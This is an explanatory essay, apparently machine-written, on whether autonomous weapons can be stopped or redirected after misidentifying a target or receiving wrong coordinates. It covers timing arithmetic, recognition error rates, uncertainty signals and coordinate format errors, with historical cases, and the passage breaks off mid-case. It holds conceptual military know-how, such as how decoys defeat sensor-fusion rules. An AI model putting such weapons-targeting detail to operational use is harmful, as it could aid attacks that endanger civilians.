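# Whether autonomous weapons can be corrected in time after a misidentified target or corrupted coordinates

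## What correcting an autonomous weapon means, and how much time there is

An autonomous weapon, once activated, selects and attacks targets without further action by an operator. A few have been in service for decades. The Phalanx, a radar-guided gun that entered service with the US Navy in 1980, finds, tracks and shoots at missiles approaching a ship without input from the crew during the engagement. Weapons like it have operated mostly in places with hardly any civilians. In *Target Selection by Autonomous Weapon Systems* (2026), the international lawyer Aurel Sari expects this to change because machine learning can recognise more kinds of target in busier surroundings.

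Near civilians, two mistakes matter most. One is misidentification, which means treating a person or object as a valid target when it is not, such as mistaking a school bus for a troop carrier. The other is attacking the wrong place because the target position was outdated, mistyped or altered, or because the weapon's reading of its own position is wrong. Here, *corrupted coordinates* refers to all of these position errors. People make both mistakes with ordinary weapons too, and sometimes they notice while the weapon is still on its way. Whether noticing helps depends on the order of events in the attack and how much time is left.

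### The engagement sequence

In an attack, a person or machine finds an object, identifies it and decides to attack it. The weapon is then launched, flies and strikes. The military calls these steps the "detect-to-engage" sequence or "kill chain", according to *Principles for the Combat Employment of Weapon Systems with Autonomous Functionalities* (2021) by Robert Work, a former US deputy secretary of defense. The paper is useful mainly for its examples of which steps machines already perform.

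A semi-autonomous weapon attacks only targets an operator has selected, though it may steer itself to them. Heat-seeking missiles and satellite-guided bombs are semi-autonomous. So is the HARM, an American missile that homes in on radar transmissions, because it is useful only if a crew fires it at a known or likely radar. With these weapons, the six steps happen in the order just given, and a person chooses the target before launch.

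With an autonomous weapon, the operator launches first, and the weapon finds, identifies and selects the target afterwards. The Israeli Harpy is an early example. It is a loitering munition, an armed drone that circles an area before diving on a target, and it searches for radars of a type its users have specified. People still do part of the selecting because, as Sari points out, they define the category of target in advance and the weapon looks for members of it. A wrong strike can therefore result from a badly defined category as well as from a bad match.

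The Pentagon's definition also includes operator-supervised autonomous weapons, which a person watches and can override, according to DefenseScoop's *Pentagon updates guidance for development, fielding and employment of autonomous weapon systems* (2023). The ship- and land-based air defences Aegis and Patriot can run in this mode. The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) uses a similar definition of autonomy. According to its *Autonomy, artificial intelligence and robotics* (2019), the user of an autonomous weapon does not know the specific target, or the exact time and place of the attack. A supervisor deciding whether to correct the weapon therefore has no plan at that level of detail to check its behaviour against.

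Decision-support systems are software that proposes or ranks targets for people to approve, and they do not fire. A mistake in their output can affect an attack only if a person approves it, and then only through whatever weapon that person uses. In a 2017 count by the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute, cited by the ICRC, 49 of 154 existing weapon systems with some autonomy in targeting met the ICRC's definition of an autonomous weapon, and 50 used automatic target recognition only to support a human decision.

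The lines between these groups are less clear than the definitions suggest. The Altius, a drone from the American company Anduril, can apparently carry out a whole mission by itself, yet its operators reportedly make the final call on each target. Just Security's *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul* concludes from cases like this that a weapon's category depends on how a military uses it as well as how it is built. *Defining Autonomy*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, argues that targeting software should count as part of an autonomous weapon system. When asking whether errors can be corrected, it seems better to treat the software and the weapon separately, because there is time to recheck a wrong entry on a target list but not the target of a drone already in its final dive.

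### Five things that "corrected" can mean

When an official or a manufacturer promises that people can correct a weapon's errors, the promise may refer to quite different moments.

A mistake is easiest to correct before the weapon fires, because the operator only has to withhold the shot. In C-RAM, a system that protects American bases by shooting down incoming rockets and mortar rounds, radars detect and track each round, and software marks out sectors around friendly aircraft where the guns must not fire. A person then verifies the target and presses a button to authorise the shot. *Autonomous Weapons and Operational Risk* (Scharre, 2016) presents this as a good division of labour, because the machine keeps better track of aircraft than a person could and the person can still react to something that nobody programmed for.

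After launch, the only option left is usually to abort the attack by steering the weapon away, disarming it or making it self-destruct. Aborting an attack on a valid target, known as a false abort, wastes a weapon and may leave a real threat in place. This risk is one reason operators hesitate to abort.

Redirecting a weapon to another target or another piece of ground requires somebody to know what is at the new location. In a village, moving the impact fifty metres away from one house may put it on another.

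People can also stop a weapon before its next shot, though this comes too late for anyone the first shot hit. In the 2003 Iraq war, American Patriot batteries shot down two friendly aircraft, a British Tornado and a US Navy F-18. Human operators took part in both engagements and did not prevent them. But they quickly regained control afterwards, and Scharre credits them with keeping two separate incidents from turning into a long series.

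The last kind of correction is repair, in which engineers change the software or staff correct a database so that the next mission goes better. Even a weapon that nobody can reach in flight can be corrected in this sense.

Only stopping the weapon before launch, aborting its attack or redirecting it can save the people the first wrong strike would hit. Once the weapon is in the air, success depends mainly on how much time remains before impact.

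### The timing condition

An abort works only if all the steps it requires fit into the time that is left:

> time to notice + time to decide + time to send the command + time to manoeuvre < time from the first detectable sign of the error to impact

The *point of no return* is the last moment at which a stop command can still prevent or move the impact. The *correction window* is the time between the first detectable sign of the error and that point. Noticing the error, deciding how to respond and sending the command must all happen within this window.

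The manoeuvre is the easiest part to calculate. A weapon that accelerates sideways at a constant rate *a* covers a distance *d* = ½*at*² in time *t*, so it needs *t* = √(2*d*/*a*). To move the impact 50 m at 10 m/s², roughly the acceleration of gravity, it needs √(2 × 50 / 10), or about 3.2 seconds. Moving the impact four times as far takes only twice as long, because the time grows with the square root of the distance. A real weapon would need slightly more time, because fins and rotors take a moment to respond.

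Suppose, for illustration, that an operator needs 5 seconds to notice that something is wrong and 3 seconds to decide, and that the command takes 1 second to arrive. Adding 3.2 seconds for the manoeuvre brings the total to 12.2 seconds.

A drone flying at 30 m/s will hit a target 500 m away in about 17 seconds. If the operator's screen shows at that distance that the "military truck" is an ambulance, there is time to act, with 4 to 5 seconds to spare. If the picture becomes clear only at 300 m, the drone is 10 seconds from impact, and the same operator, reacting just as fast over the same radio link, is about 2 seconds too late. For the operator to act in time, the picture must become clear while the drone is still at least about 365 m away.

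The point of no return for this drone is 3.2 seconds before impact, when it is about 95 m from the target. An operator who presses the button when the drone is 100 m away is too late, because the command takes a second to arrive and the drone covers 30 m in that time.

A faster weapon travels farther in the same 12.2 seconds. The figures in the table are illustrative and assume the same 50 m shift at the same acceleration.

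| Weapon | Speed | Distance | Flight time | The error must show at least this far from the target |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cruise missile | 880 km/h | 800 km | about 55 minutes | about 3 km |
| Short-range missile | 300 m/s (average) | 6 km | 20 seconds | about 3.6 km |
| Drone, final approach | 30 m/s | 500 m | about 17 seconds | about 365 m |

For the short-range missile, the operator has to notice the error within roughly the first 8 seconds of flight. The cruise missile's operator may also have only seconds, even though the missile flies for almost an hour. If the coordinates are wrong and the first sign of this is a picture from the missile's own camera 2 km from the target, the operator has about 8 seconds left at 880 km/h. The operator could not have corrected the error in the 54 minutes before that, because nothing happened that could have revealed it.

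A long flight gives people time to correct an error when the evidence lies somewhere other than in front of the weapon. An analyst may check the coordinates again after launch and find the building on a no-strike list, the record of protected places that forces must not attack. Because that evidence was available from the beginning, the correction window is most of an hour. The strike can still go ahead if nobody is checking, if they notice the error too late, or if they have no way to reach the missile.

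With a semi-autonomous weapon, people choose the target before launch and can keep questioning that choice while the weapon flies. An autonomous weapon may leave them much less time because it selects the target itself during the flight. A Harpy can stay in the air for more than two and a half hours, but for nearly all of that time it may not have selected a target, so there is no wrong one to notice. It may make a bad match only when it turns towards the object, and the supervisor then has only the length of the dive to respond. At the illustrative speed and distance above, that is 17 seconds. People can still spot trouble earlier, for instance if they learn that the search area contains a civilian airport radar, but such a warning concerns the whole mission and does not show them which object the weapon is about to hit.

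The ICRC says that a supervisor needs situational awareness, enough time to intervene, and a mechanism for intervening. Under the timing condition, none of these can make up for another, because a supervisor without awareness never notices the error and one without a radio link can never send the correction. *Autonomous Cyber Weapons as AI-Enabled Digital Harms* (Nayak, Malik and colleagues, 2026) proposes a score for human control over cyber weapons. One component is the interval between an action becoming observable and becoming irreversible, which is close to a correction window. It has a weight of 0.10 in the total, while the ability to override has a weight of 0.30, figures that the paper describes as illustrative. Because the components are added together, a high score for override can hide a lack of time to use it, so the paper calls for a separate check on each component.

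#### A case with recorded times

Published accounts of aborts rarely give timings, but one from the air campaign over Kosovo does. On 17 April 1999 two American F-15E aircraft went to attack a mobile radar in Serbia. One of them launched an AGM-130 at coordinates supplied by the air operations centre. An officer in the aircraft flew the weapon remotely, using the picture from an infrared sensor in its nose, so it was not autonomous. As it neared the coordinates, the crew still could not find the radar. Twelve seconds before impact the picture improved, and they saw what looked like a church steeple. Three seconds before impact the officer announced that he was ditching the weapon, and he steered it into an empty field several hundred metres away. The tape later showed the outline of a Serbian Orthodox church, and nothing that anyone could positively identify as a radar.

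Noticing and deciding took about nine seconds in this case, compared with eight in the worked example. One incident is weak evidence about averages, and the conditions were favourable. The crew was trained, had only one weapon to look after, and was already worried because the radar was missing. Their hands were also on the controls, so they could send the command with hardly any delay, but they still used three quarters of the time they had.

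The last three seconds do not fit the sideways formula, since turning at 10 m/s² for that long would move the impact by only 45 m. The weapon probably turned harder, came down short of the church, or both. At an assumed speed of 200 m/s, a weapon is still 600 m from its target three seconds before impact, and steering it into the ground early is much easier than steering it around a building. The point of no return therefore depends on what lies along the approach. If there had been houses in front of the church, the crew might have had no good option left.

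Disarming the weapon can also save time. If a command could switch off the fuse almost instantly, no time would be needed for the manoeuvre, and the total would fall from 12.2 to 9 seconds. The drone operator who recognised the ambulance at 300 m would then have one second to spare. The drone would still crash into the ambulance, but it wouldn't explode.

### Damage before people regain control

The timing condition deals with one weapon on its way to one target. Scharre, who works at the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, leaves the legal and moral debate aside and asks more broadly what happens when an autonomous system stops doing what its operators intended. In his account, operators control a system by predicting how it will behave, so that they use it only where it works, and by taking corrective action when it goes wrong. Prediction fails sooner or later,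 because nobody can test a complex system in every situation it will meet. The risk then depends on how much harm the system can do before people regain control, which Scharre calls its damage potential.

A weapon's damage potential depends on the power of its warhead and the kind of target, the delay between failure and correction, the speed of engagements, the amount of ammunition on board, and the area the weapon can reach. Scharre gives no formula, so the numbers here are only a rough illustration. Suppose a faulty armed drone fires once a minute and its operators need three and a half minutes to understand the problem and shut it down. It will make four wrong strikes, unless it runs out of missiles first. If ten drones carry the same software and all meet the conditions that trigger the fault, the total is forty wrong strikes.

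Much of his argument depends on the step from one drone to ten. People make mistakes in war all the time, but thousands of soldiers are very unlikely to make the same mistake at the same moment, as copies of a program can.

Scharre compares radar-hunting weapons that could all share one sensor and one targeting algorithm. If that algorithm mistakes civilian objects for enemy radars, the damage from a HARM is limited because it flies for only about four and a half minutes, a wrong object has to lie within its narrow field of view while the seeker is active, and the crew can decide not to fire another. A Harpy can also hit only one wrong target, but it searches a wide area for more than thirty times as long, so it is more likely to find one, and operators may be unable to recall those already in the air. A reusable drone with several missiles would be worse than either if it chose its own targets,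 since it could keep firing until it ran out of missiles. It would be much less dangerous if a person had to approve each shot. A longer flight gives people more time to intervene if they can see what the weapon is doing and can reach it, but otherwise it gives the weapon more time to find something it should not hit.

Having a person on the loop does not automatically reduce the damage a weapon could do. Scharre compares this to a self-driving car in dense traffic at highway speed, where putting a steering wheel in front of an inattentive passenger gives only the illusion of control. If a weapon shoots faster than its supervisor can react, the supervisor cannot use the override in time.

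A serious objection to these concerns is that people are not a very safe baseline. Work cites an analysis of operations in Afghanistan in which misidentification accounted for about half of the civilian casualties that US forces caused, and human operators made most of those misidentifications. Better recognition software might prevent many of them. Scharre grants that an autonomous weapon may fail less often than one under human control, but he is concerned about what happens when it does fail. The total harm depends on both how often a weapon errs and how many wrong strikes follow each error. In the illustration above, a drone that errs half as often as a human crew but makes four wrong strikes each time, where the crew would have stopped after one, does twice as much harm overall. A fast enough shutdown or a low enough error rate would reverse this result, and neither Work nor Scharre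 offers measured rates for both sides that would settle the comparison.

Scharre's measure is also less informative about single-use weapons. For a loitering munition, the damage potential is at most one warhead on one wrong target, however quickly its operators react, but the people near that target need to know whether the abort comes in time. His essay is also ten years old, and he wrote then that autonomous weapons "generally do not exist", with the Harpy as an exception. Just Security reports that in February 2025 Russia deployed the V2U, a loitering munition that, according to Ukrainian intelligence, can select and attack targets even where radio control is impossible. If that is right, nobody can send it a stop command in those conditions, and a human supervisor cannot use its correction window.

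The US military faced the same trade-off with LOCAAS, a small flying weapon developed after the 1991 Gulf War to hunt mobile missile launchers. It could fly 70 miles and then search 62 square miles for anything that matched its target library. It passed its tests, but the Pentagon never fielded it. Work explains that Pentagon leaders considered the risk of unintended attacks too high, especially as the search area or mission length grew. A data link would have let an operator step in, but it would also have made the weapon more expensive and given an enemy something new to attack.

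## Misidentified targets: how the error arises and whether the weapon can detect it

LOCAAS relied on automatic target recognition, software that takes data from a camera, heat sensor or radar, finds the objects in it and labels each one. In 2019 the ICRC found that the autonomous weapons then in service generally did this with fixed rules, looking for the known signature of a missile, a ship or a radar. Telling an army truck from a bus on a village road is much harder, and developers now train neural networks for such tasks on large collections of labelled images.

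### From sensor image to target

Suppose a loitering munition is searching for army trucks, and a bus full of passengers comes into view. The software goes through several steps before it treats the bus as a target, and an error can occur at any of them.

The sensor first turns the scene into an image, which may contain very little detail. In HIT-UAV, a public collection of heat images from drones flying at 60 to 130 metres, a typical pedestrian fills a box of 12 by 19 pixels (Zhang and Su, 2026, *Correctness Metric Matters*). Radar works at night and through cloud, but its images are full of speckle, a grain that makes shapes hard to read. Even a slightly different viewing angle can change which parts of a vehicle reflect most strongly (Zhou, Liu and colleagues, 2025, *Fifty Years of SAR Automatic Target Recognition*), so two radar images of the same truck can look quite different, and a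 truck can look like a bus. Trees or buildings may also hide half the vehicle.

In the next step, detection, the software picks out the parts of the image that might contain an object. Lincoln Laboratory, an American research centre, proposed a radar system in 1993 that discards empty background in a quick first pass, then removes natural clutter in a closer look. Some clutter gets through. Zhang and Su point out that in heat images, warm pavement or the leftover heat of a vehicle can resemble a pedestrian. The software can also overlook real objects or people. If it misses a family standing beside a tank, the weapon has the right target but no record of the family.

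The software then classifies the object. A standard classifier has to choose one of the classes it was trained on. If those are tanks, army trucks and cars, it gives a bus whichever of those labels fits best. For a long, boxy vehicle in a blurred image, that may well be "army truck".

An enemy can cause misidentification on purpose. A decoy gives a worthless object the shape or heat of a target, and camouflage makes a real target look like something else. The ICRC warns that people can trick machine-learning systems into mistakes that no human would make. Civilians may suffer even when the deception is not aimed at them. If fighters disguise their trucks as delivery vans and developers respond by widening the "army truck" category, more real delivery vans will match it.

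The classifier gives each label a confidence score, for example between 0 and 1. The weapon treats the object as a target only if the score passes a threshold. Lowering the threshold causes the weapon to target more civilian vehicles, and raising it causes the weapon to miss more military ones. If the scores of buses and army trucks overlap, no threshold eliminates both errors.

Finally, tracking software links the object from one frame to the next so that the weapon can follow it. The software can move a correct label to the wrong vehicle. If the bus overtakes a real army truck in a cloud of dust, the track may jump to the bus, which then carries the truck's label and high score.

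### Why most alarms can be wrong

Even an accurate detector produces mostly false alarms if real targets are rare. Suppose that 1% of the vehicles in an area are military, and that the detector finds 95% of them and wrongly flags 2% of the rest. Among 10,000 vehicles, 100 are military, and the detector flags 95 of those. It also flags 198 of the 9,900 civilian vehicles. Of its 293 alarms, 95 are correct:

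> share of alarms that are correct = (0.01 × 0.95) / (0.01 × 0.95 + 0.99 × 0.02) ≈ 32%

The manufacturer could truthfully advertise this detector as 98% accurate, because it labels 9,797 of the 10,000 vehicles correctly. But two out of three vehicles it labels as targets are civilian.

The result depends heavily on who is on the road. The same detector, with the same error rates, gives these results:

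| Military share of all vehicles | Share of alarms that are correct |
|---|---|
| 0.1% | about 5% |
| 1% | about 32% |
| 10% | about 84% |
| 50% | about 98% |

Commanders can influence the share of vehicles that are military by choosing where and when to use the weapon, but that share can also change without their knowledge. If a ceasefire starts and families drive home along a road that only the army was using, a larger share of the weapon's alarms will be false, even though the weapon has not changed. To make 95% of alarms correct when only 1% of vehicles are military, developers would have to cut the false-alarm rate from 2% to about 0.05%, or one civilian vehicle in 2,000.

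The 95% and 2% are invented, and measured error rates depend heavily on the images. Zhou and colleagues report that recent software scores almost perfectly on MSTAR, a 1990s collection of radar images of vehicles. *ATRNet-STAR* (2025), which presents a larger radar collection, cautions that MSTAR's images were taken in ideal conditions and cannot show that the problem is solved.

Results on messier images are far worse. Hirsch, Hopgood and colleagues (2026), in *Cross-modal learning for SAR target recognition using optical vision foundation models*, used radar images of ordinary traffic in Dayton, Ohio, with ten classes of civilian vehicle. Their best method labelled 33.3% of the test images correctly, while random guessing would get 10%. One reason is that the training images included 364,291 sedans but only 612 buses and 353 articulated lorries. Accuracy rose to 52.2% when they counted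 sedans, SUVs, pickups and vans as a single class of light vehicle. However, software that always answered "light vehicle" would have scored 40%, because light vehicles made up that share of the test images.

None of this measures how often software mistakes a bus for an army truck, because the Dayton images contain no military vehicles. Public collections of military images include few civilian vehicles. DSIAC, which the US Army released for developing target recognition, covers ten kinds of vehicle. Only two are civilian, a pickup and a sport vehicle, according to the list in *FDCT* (2025). *Comparative Study of Out-of-the-Box Technology for Automatic Target Detection and Recognition* (2026) used new, militarily relevant images that included cars, buses and tanks, but it merged them all into one class, "vehicle", so that it could include software trained on civilian images. A detector could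 therefore get a perfect score without being able to tell a bus from a tank. Armed forces may have better figures of their own, but outsiders cannot judge a claimed error rate without knowing which civilian vehicles were in the test.

### Why repeated frames are weak confirmation

A second check would remove most of the false alarms if it were independent of the first. With the same error rates, it would again flag about 90 of the 95 military vehicles but only 4 of the 198 civilian ones, so 96% of the remaining alarms would be correct. A designer could also let the weapon attack only after ten video frames in a row agree, which takes a third of a second at 30 frames a second. If the frames were independent, the weapon would mistake a civilian vehicle for a military one in all ten about once in 10¹⁷ cases.

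Errors in successive frames are not independent. A thirtieth of a second after the detector mistakes a bus for a truck, the distance and angle are nearly the same, and the software still has the same weakness in recognizing buses. If the detector misidentifies the same civilian vehicle again nine times out of ten, a second frame removes only 20 of the 198 false alarms, and the share of alarms that are correct rises from 32% to 34%.

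Neighbouring frames in the DSIAC recordings are very similar. Each vehicle drove in a circle at 10 miles per hour in front of a camera that took 30 frames a second, so it moved about 15 centimetres between frames. One minute of video therefore yields 1,800 images but far fewer different views. *YOLOatr* (2025) divides these images into training and test sets in two ways. In the first, both sets come from the same distances, while in the second, the training images are from close up and the test images from farther away. The second split is the better guide to a weapon's performance, because a weapon will rarely encounter a vehicle at exactly the distances in its training data.

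Separate human observers can also share a mistake. *We Shot the Wrong People* (Ramos, 2026) describes a 2009 firefight in Afghanistan in which Ramos led a platoon of US Army Rangers. Radio intercepts indicated that the enemy was closing in, his snipers reported enemy movement, and his machine-gun team confirmed it. He authorised them to fire, they engaged the wrong location, and two Rangers were wounded. The snipers and gunners were probably watching the same movement, and the intercepts may already have led them to expect an enemy. If so, their agreement was much weaker evidence than three independent reports would have been.

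A weapon gets better confirmation from a view that could have contradicted the first one, such as another angle or another kind of sensor.

### How software can signal doubt

A weapon can detect a misidentification only if the wrong object produces different sensor data from a real target. The data may differ if the picture is blurred, the vehicle is unfamiliar, or a tank-shaped decoy gives off no engine heat. Developers have several ways to make the weapon flag such differences.

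#### Calibrated confidence

A confidence score is calibrated if it matches how often the software is right, so that out of 100 detections scored 0.8, about 80 are correct. The usual measure of calibration error is the average gap between the score and the actual share of correct detections. An error of 0.06 means scores are off by about six percentage points on average.

Zhang and Su found that a standard training method for improving calibration made it worse on the HIT-UAV heat images. The method counts a detection as correct only if the area shared by the software's box and the true box is at least half the total area they cover. For a person who fills 4 by 12 pixels, a box that is off by two pixels sideways and one vertically scores only 0.30, even though it is visibly on the person. Training therefore lowered the software's confidence in many good detections. The calibration error rose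 in all three groups of images tested, for instance from 0.065 to 0.073 in the middle group. Scoring boxes by distance instead of overlap corrected much of the problem, at least when calibration was also measured by distance. The changes are small, but they suggest that a safeguard developed for large objects in ordinary photographs may not work on the tiny ones in drone images. The test also required the software only to find people, not to tell soldiers from civilians.

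A detector's calibration can also fail when the weapon moves to a new place. Suppose developers calibrated a detector on images in which half the vehicles were military, so that nine out of ten vehicles scoring 0.9 were military. If vehicles look the same in an area where only 1% are military, about one in twelve of those scoring 0.9 will be military. A military vehicle is nine times as likely as a civilian one to get that score, but civilian vehicles outnumber military ones by 99 to one, so the odds that the vehicle is military are 9 to 99. Software could correct for this given the true share of military vehicles, but in a war that share is often a guess.

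#### Unfamiliar inputs

Software can also estimate how much an input differs from everything in the classifier's training data and warn when the difference is large. In principle, this could flag a bus if the training data included no buses.

*4th Multi-modal Aerial View Image Challenge* (Inkawhich, Thorp and colleagues, 2025) reports on a competition that tested this with radar images like those from Dayton. Teams had to classify vehicles and flag unfamiliar inputs. Flagging is usually scored by AUROC, the probability that the software rates a random unfamiliar input as stranger than a random familiar one, so 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. *CSRN* (Liu, Wang and Zhao, 2025) describes the winning entry, which classified 31.8% of the vehicles correctly and had an AUROC of 0.77. The fourth-placed team classified only 22.6% correctly but had the best AUROC, 0.88, which still means getting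 the order wrong in 12% of comparisons. Four teams are too few to prove that accuracy comes at the expense of recognising the unfamiliar, but a buyer who looked only at accuracy would have chosen one of the systems that were weaker at flagging unfamiliar objects.

Unknown objects that closely resemble a known class are the hardest to catch. *Evidence-Guided Unknown Rejection for High-Confidence Near-Known Unknowns* (2026) focuses on these because a classifier may accept them with high confidence, as it might a civilian fire engine built on an army truck chassis. Recalibration changes what the confidence score means, but it does not check whether the object has the features of an army truck. *FindMeIfYouCan* (2025), a benchmark made of everyday images, groups unknown objects by their similarity to known ones and counts separately those that software overlooks and those it mistakes for something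 known. A weapon maker would need the second count for civilian vehicles that resemble military ones.

#### Disagreement between models

Developers can train several neural networks separately and treat disagreement between them as a sign of doubt. A method that takes less computation shows one network several altered copies of the same image. If a small change to the image changes the answer, the first answer probably rested on weak evidence. *Uncertainty Aware Human-machine Collaboration in Camouflaged Object Detection* (2025) uses this second method on 2,500 public images, half of which contain a camouflaged object.

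Agreement is less informative because networks that learned from the same images have the same gaps, so five of them may all call the bus an army truck. *Confidence Calibration under Ambiguous Ground Truth* (2026) cites experiments by Ovadia and colleagues in which the confidence estimates of such groups of networks became markedly less reliable when the inputs no longer resembled the training data. This is a serious weakness because the warning matters most in unfamiliar conditions.

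#### A second kind of sensor

A colour camera and a heat camera fail for different reasons, so agreement between them is stronger evidence than agreement between two frames from one camera. But both cameras view the same scene from the same place, so *Uncertainty-Aware Multimodal Anti-UAV Detection via Evidential Fusion and Conflict-Discounted Belief Aggregation* (Suttorp, Mohammadi Ziabari and Alsahag, 2026) avoids formulas that treat them as independent sources of evidence. The paper's software divides each camera's result into belief that a target is present, belief that it is not, and uncertainty.

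Suppose the colour camera gives 90% to "target" and 5% to "no target", while the heat camera gives 5% to "target" and 90% to "no target". Each leaves 5% for uncertainty. A simple averaging rule splits the belief evenly between the two answers but keeps uncertainty at 5%, even though the cameras disagree. The rule that Suttorp and colleagues chose first measures the conflict by multiplying each pair of opposing beliefs and adding the results, 0.9 × 0.9 + 0.05 × 0.05 ≈ 0.81. In its simplest form, it then shrinks every belief by that proportion and adds what it removes to the uncertainty, which rises to 82%.

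The test used videos of small drones in the sky. The system scored 0.670 for accuracy with both cameras, 0.604 with the heat camera alone and 0.598 with the colour camera alone. Its calibration error was 0.057. The special treatment of conflict made no measurable difference, because a drone was visible in nearly every frame and the cameras' outputs rarely conflicted. The rule may work better where conflicts do occur, but this test could not show that. The combined uncertainty was also a poor predictor of whether the software had located the drone correctly, with an AUROC of 0.626.

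The design would also work poorly against decoys. When one camera finds nothing, the software treats this as missing information, not as evidence that no target is there. That makes sense for a drone that has flown behind a cloud. But if the colour camera is 90% sure of a tank and the heat camera finds nothing because the "tank" is a cold wooden dummy, the combined belief in a target is still about 86%. A weapon that relied on this rule would probably attack the dummy and anyone standing near it.

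#### Refusing to classify

Any of these signals can make the software withhold a label. Suttorp and colleagues' system reports a drone only if the combined belief favours one and the uncertainty is below a limit. Otherwise it reports that no drone is there. Withholding a label does little harm while a weapon is still searching, since it can carry on. Once the weapon is diving at something, withholding a label protects people only if it also triggers an abort, and choosing the threshold for an abort is a separate problem.

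Even a good refusal system leaves many errors when targets are rare. Suppose it rejects 80% of the false alarms in the example above and only 10% of the correct ones. About 40 alarms for civilian vehicles and 86 for military ones remain, so nearly one alarm in three is still wrong.

#### Computing time

These checks take much less time than the 5 seconds the operator in the earlier example needed to notice an error. Suttorp and colleagues' system processed at least 38 frames a second, or about 26 milliseconds per frame, and a drone flying at 30 m/s covers less than a metre in that time. Running five such models one after another would take about 130 milliseconds, during which the drone would fly about 4 metres. A small weapon may have a slower processor than the one in the test, and Zhou and colleagues list limited onboard computing power as an obstacle to radar recognition.

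Lack of detail in the image may delay identification more than slow software does. With an ordinary camera, a vehicle covers 25 times as many pixels at one-fifth the distance, so the software may not be able to tell a bus from a truck until late in the approach. The F-15E crew over Kosovo would not have seen the church steeple any earlier with faster software.

### When the label is right and the attack is wrong

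Some errors leave no trace in the sensor data. Article 36, a British organisation that works on weapons policy, distinguishes a weapon's *target profile*, the sensor readings that make it attack, from the things its users want to hit. In *Target profiles* (2019), it gives the example of an anti-vehicle mine that reacts to a weight of more than 150 kg. Both a tank and a school bus match this profile. A weapon that detects the heat of vehicle engines has the same problem on a road that soldiers and civilians share. In both cases the sensor reading is correct, but the profile covers more than the commander wants to attack.

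A more detailed profile reduces this problem but does not eliminate it. A farmer might buy an old army truck to carry vegetables, and the classifier would correctly label it an army truck. The score would be high, the vehicle would look just like the training images, and the heat and colour cameras would give matching results. No method for signalling doubt would detect the mistake, which lies in treating every army truck as a military target. Similarly, "soldier" may be an accurate label for somebody who is badly wounded or trying to surrender, and whom it would be unlawful to attack.

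Ramos gives the example of a child crouching by a road, who might be playing, hiding, injured or planting a bomb. Software could label the child correctly in all four cases and still not determine what is happening. He argues that more data and computing power will not solve this, because deciding what such a scene means takes judgement. The ICRC similarly wrote in 2019 that computer vision has no understanding of meaning or context.

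Context often leaves visible signs, and developers could train software to recognise some of them, such as a red cross on a roof, raised hands or a white flag. A weapon could then detect some errors that it cannot detect today. Article 36 expects that future target profiles may take some context into account. Ramos thinks software that combined sensor feeds and pointed out contradictions might have changed what happened in 2009, but he opposes letting it make the decision. But a sign helps only if the weapon's sensors can pick it up from their angle and developers have trained the software to recognise it, and the farmer's truck carries no sign.

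A person watching the same video would not necessarily do better than the software, because a video of an army truck may not show who owns it. People have an advantage when they know something the video doesn't show, perhaps because they watched the farm all morning or because an aid agency told them it uses old army trucks in the area.

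## Wrong coordinates before launch: outdated records, typing errors and format errors

Many guided weapons do not recognise what they hit. A satellite-guided bomb flies to the latitude, longitude and height that somebody loaded before the attack, even if a school stands there. Autonomous weapons also depend on coordinates, which operators use to set the area the weapon may search. Coordinate errors arise on the ground, often long before launch, so people have much more time to find them than a drone operator who recognises an ambulance at 300 metres. Yet in three strikes with semi-autonomous weapons, in 1999, 2001 and 2026, nobody stopped the attack in time.

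### How coordinates get into a weapon

Targeting a building usually starts with an analyst, who finds it in satellite images and measures its position. The analyst enters the coordinates in a database with a description, such as "naval facility". Planners may copy that entry onto a target list years later. After a commander approves the target, other staff convert the coordinates into the weapon's format and load them. In an urgent attack, a soldier near the target may instead read the coordinates over the radio to an aircrew, who type them in.

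The weapon cannot check whether its coordinates are correct. A manufacturer who calls a bomb accurate to 5 metres means that it usually lands within 5 metres of the coordinates it received. If those coordinates are 600 metres from the intended building, the bomb will usually land 595 to 605 metres from it. A more accurate bomb would be more likely to hit whatever is at the wrong coordinates.

An error in the target's height also changes where a bomb lands. If the loaded height is 30 metres too great and the bomb descends at 60 degrees to the ground, it passes through a point 30 metres above the target and lands about 17 metres beyond it (30 / tan 60°), which in a town may be the house next door.

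Sometimes the coordinates are right but the description is out of date, for instance because an army has left a barracks and a clinic has moved in. Plotting the coordinates on a map can show that they point to the wrong building, but not that the building's use has changed. Only newer information about who uses the building can show that. An outdated description is a misidentification stored in a database, where it may stay for years.

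### Format and typing errors

Some forces and devices write latitude in degrees and minutes with a decimal fraction, while others use degrees, minutes and seconds. A degree contains 60 minutes, and a minute contains 60 seconds. On the ground, one minute of latitude is about 1,852 metres and one second is about 31 metres.

Suppose a target lies at 34 degrees 30.50 minutes north. Half a minute is 30 seconds, so this means 34 degrees, 30 minutes and 30 seconds. If somebody reads "30.50" as 30 minutes and 50 seconds, the position moves north by 20 seconds:

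> 20/60 × 1,852 m ≈ 617 m

The same slip in longitude would move the point about 510 metres at this latitude, because lines of longitude converge towards the poles.

Software can catch some of these misreadings. If the two decimals form the number *n*, the correct reading is 0.6*n* seconds and the wrong one is *n* seconds, an error of 0.4*n* seconds of latitude, or about 12.3*n* metres. When *n* is 60 or more, the misreading produces an impossible position, because seconds must be below 60, and a program that checks for this will reject it. This covers 40 of the 100 possible endings. An ending of "00" causes no error, and the other 59 give a valid but wrong position, between 12 and about 730 metres from the correct one.

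Small coordinate errors are hard to notice because the point is usually still in the same town. Larger ones are easier to catch. Reading 34.30 degrees as 34 degrees 30 minutes moves the point 22 kilometres, and anyone who plots it may notice that the terrain doesn't fit the target. Typing errors also vary in size. Military grid references give positions in metres, so swapping the second and third digits of 54370 moves the point by 900 metres, while swapping the last two moves it by only 63. Even correctly copied numbers can be wrong if the sender and the receiver use maps based on different models of the Earth's shape. Near Tokyo, older Japanese coordinates differ from satellite navigation coordinates by more than 400 metres.

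#### A receiver that gave its own position

On 5 December 2001, an American air controller was calling in strikes on Taliban positions near Sayd Alim Kalay, a village north of Kandahar in Afghanistan. According to a Washington Post report from March 2002, he had worked out the Taliban's coordinates on a handheld GPS receiver when its battery ran out. He replaced the battery, and the receiver restarted showing its own position. He did not notice, and passed those coordinates to a B-52 bomber's crew. Their satellite-guided bomb killed three American soldiers and at least five of their Afghan allies, and slightly wounded Hamid Karzai, who soon became Afghanistan's interim leader.

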